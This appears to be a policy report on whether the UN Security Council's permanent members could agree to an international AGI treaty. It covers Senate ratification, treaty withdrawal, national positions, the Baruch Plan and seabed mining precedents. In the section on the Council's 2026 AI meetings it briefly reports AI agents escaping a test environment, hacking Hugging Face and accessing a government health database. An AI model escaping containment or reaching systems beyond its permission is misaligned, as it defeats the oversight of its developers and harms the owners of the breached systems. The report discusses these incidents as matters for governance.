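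China and the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day, 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. Countries that joined late would have had less say in setting up the new inspectorate. The two also joined the Paris Agreement on the same day, 3 September 2016, by arrangement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. They might well do the same with an AGI treaty, since neither would want to accept limits alone.

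Ten treaties are too few to give a probability for an AGI treaty, and a different ten would look different. France, for example, has never signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The table cannot show whether the United States has become less willing to ratify treaties or merely disliked the recent ones. The United States has ratified none of the last five with the Senate's approval, but the Senate voted on only one of them, the test ban, which it rejected. None of the ten treaties required a country to limit a commercial technology in which it led the world and from which it expected to make trillions of dollars.

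### What the Senate has accepted

Contested treaties are a better guide to how the U.S. Senate would treat an AGI treaty than its overall approval record. According to the Senate's website, it has approved without conditions the vast majority of treaties submitted to it. But many of those were routine treaties on matters such as tax or extradition, and presidents tend not to submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject.

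The United States signed the Genocide Convention in December 1948, two days after the General Assembly adopted it, and took almost 40 years to ratify it. The American Bar Association told senators in 1950 that the convention would intrude on matters of domestic law. Some southern senators feared it would expose racial segregation and lynching to international scrutiny. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration, trying to head off a constitutional amendment that would have limited the president's power to make treaties, promised not to pursue any human rights treaties.

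Senator William Proxmire gave more than 3,000 speeches for the Genocide Convention from 1967 onwards. The Senate approved it in February 1986 by 83 votes to 11. That majority suggests that a determined minority and a lack of urgency had held the convention up for at least part of the time. The Senate also insisted that no country could take the United States to the International Court of Justice under the convention without US consent. The United States ratified the convention only after Congress made genocide a federal crime in late 1988.

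New START, a nuclear arms treaty, went much faster. Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it on 8 April 2010, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, less than nine months later. Russia's parliament approved it in January 2011. The treaty had advantages that an AGI treaty would lack. It replaced an earlier treaty whose inspections had worked, US military leaders supported it, and it left the United States with as many deployed long-range warheads as Russia.

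Obama also won Republican votes by promising more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Thirteen Republicans voted with the 58 senators on the Democratic side. A president who wanted Republican votes for an AGI treaty might have to promise more money for military AI, which would dismay many of the treaty's supporters.

The Senate has accepted international inspectors before, but with limits on what they could do. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, although Republicans held the majority. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, both Republicans, had overseen most of the negotiations, and the chemical industry wanted the treaty. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate attached 28 conditions instead. One bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. A law that Congress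 passed the next year lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If the United States limited AGI inspections in the same way, other countries could demand similar exemptions, and inspectors might never see the systems that mattered most.

A new international agency with its own income would be especially hard to get through the Senate. Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention because of its rules on deep-sea mining, under which an international authority would license miners and collect royalties. States rewrote those rules in 1994, partly to satisfy the United States. The US Navy and major business groups then supported joining, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention twice. But in July 2012 the number of Republican senators publicly opposed reached 34, just enough to block it. Many of them objected to giving money and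 authority to an international body.

In September 2022, the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The vote was 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had already developed substitutes and wanted access to foreign markets, and Congress had ordered nearly the same cuts in 2020. An AGI treaty would have a much better chance if Congress had already imposed similar rules at home, because American companies would then want their foreign competitors to be bound by the same rules.

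### Joining without a Senate vote

Most US international agreements do not go through this procedure. Treaties in the constitutional sense have made up less than 7% of them since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law just as treaties do but draw their domestic authority from an Act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers.

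The Paris Agreement is the best-known recent example of an American president joining an international agreement without the Senate's approval. Obama's lawyers argued that he could accept it alone because its binding duties were mostly procedural, such as reporting on emissions, and fitted within the climate convention and existing American law. The emission targets were not binding. In the last hours of the talks in December 2015, American officials found that the final text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They had it changed to "should", since a binding duty might have required a Senate vote.

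A president could probably join a narrow AGI treaty in the same way. If American companies already had to report serious incidents to the government, the president could agree to pass the reports on to other countries. Binding limits on AI training would be much harder to justify, because a president cannot create a licensing system or pay for an agency without Congress. A 1961 law also bars the executive from committing the country to limits on its armaments except by treaty or with further legislation, and opponents could argue that the law covers military AI.

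Congress could instead approve an AGI agreement by ordinary law, as it did in 1972 for a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. This would take a simple majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Some senators would say it bypasses the constitution.

An executive agreement binds the country under international law, whoever is president, so a successor who dislikes it has to follow its rules for leaving. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. But the agreement allowed no notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and then required a year's notice, so the country remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden ordered the country back in on his first day in office, as ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits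 the Paris Agreement (Again)* reports, and it rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025. The three-year bar no longer applied, so the second exit took exactly one year, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), the depositary's official notice.

An executive agreement can therefore bind a successor only to what it requires, and only until its exit clause allows withdrawal to take effect. Trump's first administration repealed many domestic rules meant to cut emissions while the United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement, and this did not clearly breach the agreement. If an AGI agreement had the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, a new president could withdraw the United States from it by late May of the first year.

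### Leaving

Senate approval gives a treaty little protection against withdrawal. The US constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them, and presidents have long withdrawn from them on their own authority. When senators challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

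Trump has used the president's power to withdraw from treaties and international organisations more widely than any recent president. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, and its WHO membership ended a year later. In February 2025 he ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty the country belonged to. In July the government gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026.

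The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordering US withdrawal from 66 bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities and 35 others. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the International Law Commission, whose drafts became the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Many of the UN entities are offices or programmes without membership, so withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part in them or funding them, as far as the law allows.

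The memorandum left out the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. This fits an administration that still values inspections of other countries' weapons, but Trump was still reviewing international organisations when he signed the memorandum. An AGI agency that resembled those two bodies would probably have a better chance of keeping American support than one that resembled a development programme.

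The most important treaty on the list is the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026 and will leave the convention a year later, according to the United Nations (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, and that no other country has announced that it wants to leave.

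Lawyers disagree about whether a future US president could rejoin the climate convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the exit unlawful, says the next president could rejoin. But one of its lawyers warned that if the Senate had to vote again, a two-thirds majority would be nearly impossible. The same question would arise if one president took the United States out of an AGI treaty and the next wanted to return.

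Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. A December 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an Act of Congress. The Senate could demand a similar rule when it approves an AGI treaty, but no court has tested the NATO law, and a president might argue that it is unconstitutional.

The other permanent members leave treaties too, though less often. France left the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets energy investors sue governments, in December 2023, and the United Kingdom left in April 2025. For 20 years after leaving, each must still protect investments made before it left. An AGI treaty could include a similar clause so that some duties, such as protecting secrets that inspectors had learned, would continue after a state withdrew. In China and Russia, withdrawal normally goes through the same institutions as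 ratification, but this does little to prevent withdrawal when those institutions follow the leadership.

### The Senate after the 2026 elections

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November 2026 and will have a majority of 56 to 44 from January, as Newsday's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports. They will control the Foreign Relations Committee, so they could schedule hearings on an AGI treaty if the president submitted one. But if every senator voted, they would need 11 Republican votes to approve it. New START won 13 Republican votes, but in a less polarised Senate. Approving it by an ordinary law would need only four Republican votes to end a filibuster, plus the president's signature.

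A few senators already want an international agreement on advanced AI. In May 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence (Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements that prevent anyone from building superintelligence (Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

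On 23 September, a larger group of 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and wanted technical ways to check compliance, citing Cold War arms control as a model. In their letter, the senators acknowledged that safety will need cooperation with many countries but said it "must start with serious engagement" between Washington and Beijing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

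No Republican signed the letter, and even Democrats differ in emphasis. IANS reports that Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump at the same time to restrict China's access to American chips. *We Must Do Both*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee until January, as saying of the AI race with China, "We cannot lose that race". He was speaking about AI policy in general and also supports managing the risks, so his remark does not rule out an agreement that bound China equally.

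Sanders and the 17 signatories make 18 senators, 49 short of the 67 that a treaty could need, and most of them have asked for a deal with China. Support for a UN treaty on AGI is harder to find. That could change before a vote, because at the median pace negotiators would not finish a text until spring 2031. By then the United States will have held another presidential election and two more Senate elections, but most of the senators who won six-year terms in November 2026 would still be in office to vote on the treaty.

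## Why might permanent members resist a new body for AGI?

A new AGI body could give other countries power over the permanent members, slow their AI industries, expose their secrets and limit their armed forces. The United States opposes the idea most openly. China and Russia want the UN at the centre of AI governance, but neither has offered to let inspectors into its laboratories. France and the United Kingdom are more favourable, though they have mostly promoted voluntary commitments. As of December 2026, none of the five has accepted a binding international limit on building AGI.

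### Keeping a lead and making money

A country that leads in AI gives up more than its rivals if everyone accepts the same limits. This applies most to the United States, and its officials say so. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, as saying in June that when the country unleashes its private sector, "no state-directed rival can keep pace". Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. China worries instead that a cap on training could keep it in second place.

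Critics reply that a leader should negotiate while it is still ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleship each for every three of Japan's, terms that neither could have won if it had been behind Japan. Japan resented the ratio and eventually left the treaty. A lead is also less useful if the leader cannot control what it builds. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

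Commercial interests mostly reinforce national ones. They matter most to the United States, but China also exports models, and France has Mistral, the best-known European developer. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in asking the EU to rely on codes of conduct for general-purpose models. The United Kingdom wants investment from AI companies.

However, the companies disagree with one another. At the same Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a treaty might limit, called fears about AI overblown. Altman and Amodei asked for much less than an agency that could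 stop a project, but their requests make it harder for a government to argue that it is refusing oversight on behalf of its industry.

### Secrets and armed forces

All five permanent members have secrets to protect. American companies own the most valuable models, so they would lose the most if an inspector stole secrets. China and Russia allow little independent scrutiny of anything related to national security. France and the United Kingdom have fewer AI secrets, but their intelligence agencies and nuclear forces would object to foreign inspectors near their computers.

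The usual reply is that inspectors can work under managed access, as they do at chemical plants, though this is harder when the evidence is on computers. Some companies are also less protective than their governments. Roytburg reports that Amodei, in his essay, called for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. If a company can let outsiders in without losing its models, the dispute is more about who would employ the inspectors than whether anyone should inspect.

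Military use is probably the hardest objection to answer. Each of the five has nuclear weapons and expects AI to change how wars are fought, and none can be sure that the others would stop. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen also spoke of responsible use, and so did not reject all rules. The United States and Russia went further, voting against even a non-binding resolution on military AI.

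Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. This suggests that a body without any say over military projects would miss much of the danger. Generals, too, need systems that follow orders. Both points are good reasons for safety rules, but they don't give a government much reason to trust its rivals.

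### Who would control the body

Permanent members have a veto in the Security Council, but they might not have one in an AGI agency, which might decide by majority. Russia has the most reason to object, because the veto is one of its few ways to influence what other countries do about AI. It also has no leading AI company, so it might not qualify for a seat reserved for the most advanced countries. France and the United Kingdom are also well behind the leaders in AI, but they rely on the veto less. Neither has used it since 1989, and France has campaigned since 2013 for the five permanent members to refrain from using it in cases of mass atrocity.

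Supporters of a new body can point out that all five permanent members already belong to agencies where they have no veto, including the IAEA. All five would also lose the veto equally, so neither the United States nor China could block a report on a laboratory in its own country.

The United States and China each fear that the other would steer the body. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) explain the American worry in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. China's AI rules treat safety largely as the security of the regime, and one Chinese safety benchmark tests how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial disputes. If other countries adopted such standards, Chinese companies would sell abroad more easily and American companies would face higher costs.

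Chinese diplomats have a similar complaint about the United States. In 2023 China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. American export controls on chips partly support this complaint.

Unlike the White House, Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the United States should help write the rules, because China will gain influence if the United States stays away. By staying out of an AGI body, the United States would avoid being bound by it, but other countries might still adopt the body's standards, and American companies would have to meet them to sell there.

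### Would it work, and who would restrain it?

Sceptics worry both that the body would be too weak and that it would be too strong. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* remarks that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. A slow agency might approve safety rules for systems that developers had already replaced. But an agency that could close laboratories would have great power over national economies, and even more if it ran the only laboratory allowed to build AGI. Trump appealed to the fear of an overly powerful body when he called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme".

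One body could justify both worries, even though they seem contradictory. Its inspectors might find every small breach at a company that cooperated and miss a secret project elsewhere. American officials could reasonably think that their own companies, which are watched by journalists, courts and whistleblowers, would be easier to police than Chinese ones. China and Russia have their own reasons to distrust an intrusive agency, mainly because it could be used as cover for spying. These doubts apply least to France and the United Kingdom, since both already accept many international courts and inspectors.

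The IAEA's record partly supports the sceptics. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited declared sites in Iraq but missed a large secret weapons programme. States responded in 1997 by agreeing a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and access, although each country decides whether to accept it. But the agency never became a world government, and its critics have usually complained that it has too little power.

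### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt to put a new technology under international control failed for several of these reasons. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy, made up of the 11 countries then on the Security Council and Canada. On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan.

Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to plants that made material for bombs. It would license and inspect the rest and do its own research. The idea came from a report earlier that year by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The group doubted that inspectors could police national atomic plants, because the same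 plant can make fuel or bombs. If the authority alone could own such plants, any plant it did not own would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess the owner's intentions. A similar rule for AGI would make any large training run outside an approved data centre a violation, whatever the developer was training.

Baruch added penalties to the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, though permanent members would keep their veto on other matters. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

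Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

The Soviet government objected that foreign ownership and inspection would interfere with its economy and sovereignty. It also expected the authority to follow the UN majority, which then usually sided with the United States. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and factories while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans feared that they would destroy their weapons and then discover that the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Both had grounds for suspicion, since the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific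 that July, during the talks, and Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme the year before.

On 30 December the commission voted 10 to 0 to send a report based on the American plan to the Security Council, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without success, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the majority's proposals. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

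In the negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed more deeply over who had to take the first risk than over the veto, which was probably not the decisive problem. Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing useful and made Soviet agreement much less likely, but Stalin wanted a bomb and might have refused any plan that stopped him from getting one. The United States and China would have the same dispute over who takes the first risk on AGI if one had to open its laboratories before the other stopped training.

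In 1946 the leading country proposed a powerful authority and its rival refused, whereas in 2026 the leader is refusing and its main rival supports a larger role for the UN. A country's attitude to a new body therefore depends not only on its place in the race but also on who would have to reveal what, and when.

Soviet resistance softened. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic international inspections of atomic plants, which the Western countries considered inadequate. Ten years later the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, which could not take over anyone's plants and at first had no right to inspect Soviet ones.

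### The seabed mining authority

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 set up the International Seabed Authority to control deep-sea mining, which rich countries expected to be very profitable. Parts of the deep ocean floor hold lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and the convention declared these minerals the common heritage of humankind. The authority would license miners, share the proceeds and have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

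The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Among the permanent members, China and France voted for it, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States voted against. West Germany, another leading industrial country, also abstained. The main objections were to the cost of the system, compulsory sales of technology and the power of the developing countries' majority.

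By the early 1990s the convention was close to entering into force, but almost all the countries that had ratified it were developing ones, which could not easily pay for the authority. They agreed to new terms in 1994:

| Issue | Terms of 1982 | Changes in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell theirs to the Enterprise if it could not buy it on the open market | No compulsory sales |
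| Production | The authority limited output, partly to protect mines on land | No special limits |
| Fees | $1 million a year from each miner, even before mining began | No such fixed fee |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to help finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; joint ventures at first |
| Future rules | A large majority could later change the mining system for everyone | No such power |
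| Council votes | Too little influence, in the American view | Most decisions fail if a majority of any one group of interested states objects |

The last change gave the main consumers, investors and exporters of minerals separate groups of four countries each on the council that runs the authority. Three countries in one of these groups can block most decisions, but one country alone cannot. The agreement also reserves a seat for the United States without naming it, by giving one to the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force.

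The changes led most of the countries that had stayed out to join. Germany, Japan and four of the permanent members had joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never joined the convention, so its reserved seat is empty. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the deep seabed without the authority's approval.

The main obstacles in the dispute over seabed mining were money, technology and fear of being outvoted, while secrecy and the veto played little part. States overcame these obstacles for every permanent member except the United States. An AGI agency could copy the voting groups on the seabed council, so that the few countries with advanced AI could block a decision together but not alone.

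The seabed compromise was easier to reach than one on AGI would be, partly because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away. Developing countries were giving up profits they no longer expected soon. The countries that would share the benefits of AGI expect them to be very large, and the companies building it already earn billions of dollars.

### The Security Council's two meetings on AI in late 2026

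The United Kingdom chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. On 23 September 2026, France used its turn as president to hold the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France's foreign minister chaired the meeting. OpenAI had disclosed that July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

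Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face and one of the speakers, wanted companies to respond to such incidents by sharing the full records of what their agents had done. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

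The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked states to agree on minimum rules for the most advanced AI and said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. Neither the briefing nor the debate created any new obligation, but they brought the governments that would have to restrain their developers into the same room as some of those developers.

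### The United States

The American position has been consistent since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control and govern AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Landau later dismissed AI governance at the UN as a "myth" and rejected China's proposed organisation. A year after his first speech, Kratsios repeated his objection, warning against a "drift toward global governance".

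The administration's alternative is its AI Opportunity initiative, which favours light regulation and partnerships among market economies. Landau said that more than 20 countries supported it. American officials argue that private companies built the technology and that governments should not treat AI mainly as something to restrict. They also have a fair point about incentives, since many of the governments that would vote on limits have no AI industry to lose.

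The same administration has been willing to control AI at home. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. After Amodei's essay, Trump called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", but he also wrote that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. So the United States accepts government power over AI developers but objects to other governments having that power over American ones.

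The United States has accepted no binding international rules made for advanced AI. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) writes that even Xi Jinping's position differs from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

### China

China says it wants global rules made at the UN. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported talks there on an international institution to govern AI. In September 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue "a significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

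China also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasises cooperation, access for developing countries and common standards. The organization could help poorer countries use AI, but it would not carry out inspections. China would also gain influence as its founder and host, which is one reason the United States dislikes the proposal.

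None of these proposals would open Chinese AI laboratories, data centres or chip factories to foreign inspectors, or let an outside body examine military AI. China did not join the leaders of more than 20 countries who called for binding safety measures in September 2026, and it did not sign France's declaration in November. Wong and Fedasiuk mention a view that China's engagement has been more performance than substance.

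Chinese officials could argue that nobody has fairly tested whether China would accept international oversight of AI. At the Security Council in December 2024, ambassador Fu Cong said that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). China would probably not open its data centres to inspectors while the United States restricted its access to chips and refused inspections itself. But it has accepted international chemical weapons inspections on the same terms as other countries. China also requires developers to register and pass reviews before offering some AI services to the public, although other countries have no right to enforce those rules.

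### Russia

Russia's main proposal is a draft General Assembly resolution, which a committee approved in November 2026 over American and European opposition. RAPSI reports that the draft would confirm the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI and give governments a review of the first year of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says the text also calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life.

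Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, presented the vote as a choice by countries that did not want a few states and corporations dictating to them. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that he accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. This argument appeals to many governments that have no large AI companies. Russia would also give up little, because the United States and China would have to share the most.

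The draft would not bind Russia to anything or create an inspectorate, so Russia's support for the UN is weak evidence that it would accept an AGI agency with powers over Russian laboratories.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has become more active on international rules for AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Under the compact, governments would agree to keep people in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, allow independent checks and use the technology for good.

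All five permanent members belong to the G20, so it is a useful place to approach them together. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are political rather than legal. The United States could refuse to agree, or accept a version without the independent checks. The proposal does not include a new agency.

The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. It has not passed a general law on the most advanced AI, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September 2026. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. One argument for this is that a strict British law might only move companies elsewhere. But Britain would have more influence over other countries if it had already accepted the checks it wants them to accept.

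### France

France has done the most to bring AI risk to the Security Council. In December 2025 it supported a statement by four Council members on AI and international peace, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. France's argument that AI spreads dangerous expertise would place AI within the Council's responsibilities and keep it in a forum where France has a veto, though there is no evidence that this was the motive.

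China, Russia and the United States did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them attending by video. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states that signed, including France and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six states and omits the United Kingdom, but the Dutch list comes from a government that signed.

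The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Everyone agreed to share warnings of serious incidents.

Much of the declaration's wording leaves room to do less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation "would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no common limits on risk and no penalty for companies that break their promises.

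France is the only permanent member subject to binding multinational rules for advanced AI. The EU's AI Act applies there, and the European Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models. But France accepted this authority as part of an economic union whose laws it helps to write, and the Act does not cover defence. Joining an AGI agency would require a permanent member to place more trust in a larger and less friendly group of countries.

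### How positions have changed

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes international commitments on AI as mostly "soft law", which states negotiate and carry out without binding themselves. Four texts show how differently the permanent members have behaved. Of the four, only the convention can bind states, and only those that ratify it.

| Text | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
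|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | No | The EU signed | No | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement on AI, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, partly because it thought there was too little in it about national security. It signed the Paris Call 21 months later. France was missing from the September 2026 call for binding safety measures when leaders first published it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. By November, the Paris Call mentioned the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

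The United States has changed its position the most. Under Joe Biden, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's convention. Under Trump, it has rejected global governance, although it has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Because the policy changed with the president, the refusal may end when Trump's term does in January 2029.

Other objections would remain under any president, because every American and Chinese government will want to protect military secrets. The history of atomic energy and seabed mining suggests that states can negotiate over votes, fees and technology transfer, but they have found it much harder to agree which side should give up an advantage first.

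## What could be agreed sooner, or without all five permanent members?

The United States and China could agree on limits between themselves within months if both leaders wanted them. The Security Council could bind every UN member in weeks if no permanent member objected. States could also make a treaty without some of the five, as they have several times before. But a treaty that left out both the United States and China would miss almost all the companies closest to building AGI.

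| Option | Speed | Binding force | Who must consent | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, then protocols | About three years for the convention at the pace of the climate talks; longer for protocols | Binding, but the first duties are general | Each state that joins, separately for each protocol | The building of AGI, until a protocol deals with it |
| Provisional application | From signature or another agreed date | Binding, but easy to end | Each state that applies the treaty | Whatever needs a new national law |
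| Security Council resolution | Weeks to months | Binds all UN members | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no permanent member against | In practice, what the permanent members do themselves |
| US–China agreement | Weeks to months once both leaders want it | Political or legal, as they choose | Two governments | Developers in other countries |
| Treaty without some of the five | About two and a half years for the landmine ban | Binds its members only | Each state that joins | Developers in countries that stay out |

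### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention saves time because governments can join it before they have agreed on hard limits. It usually creates a secretariat, regular meetings and a duty to report, and it lets the parties adopt protocols at those meetings. They can start work on a protocol without asking the General Assembly for another mandate.

Countries in Europe and North America used this method against acid rain. In 1979 they signed a convention on cross-border air pollution that set no limits on emissions. A 1985 protocol required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. The United Kingdom, the United States and Poland stayed out, and the others went ahead. The United Kingdom remained in the convention, so it could take part in the research and meetings until it was ready to accept a limit. In 1994 it signed a new sulphur protocol that gave each country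 its own target.

The wait for a protocol can be long. States adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, and its first protocol, on smuggling, took effect in 2018. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would avoid this wait by adopting the most urgent protocols together with the convention. Negotiators would then have to settle the hard disputes at the start.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The duties are binding in the meantime, but a state can normally end its own by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

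Provisional rules can last a long time. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in January 1948, expecting a full trade organisation to follow soon. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional rules governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced them in 1995. The provisional rules had been easy for governments to accept, partly because many applied only as far as existing national laws allowed.

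A country can also admit inspectors before a treaty formally takes effect for it. In September 2013 Syria, under threat of American air strikes, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to apply it at once instead of after the usual 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally took effect for Syria.

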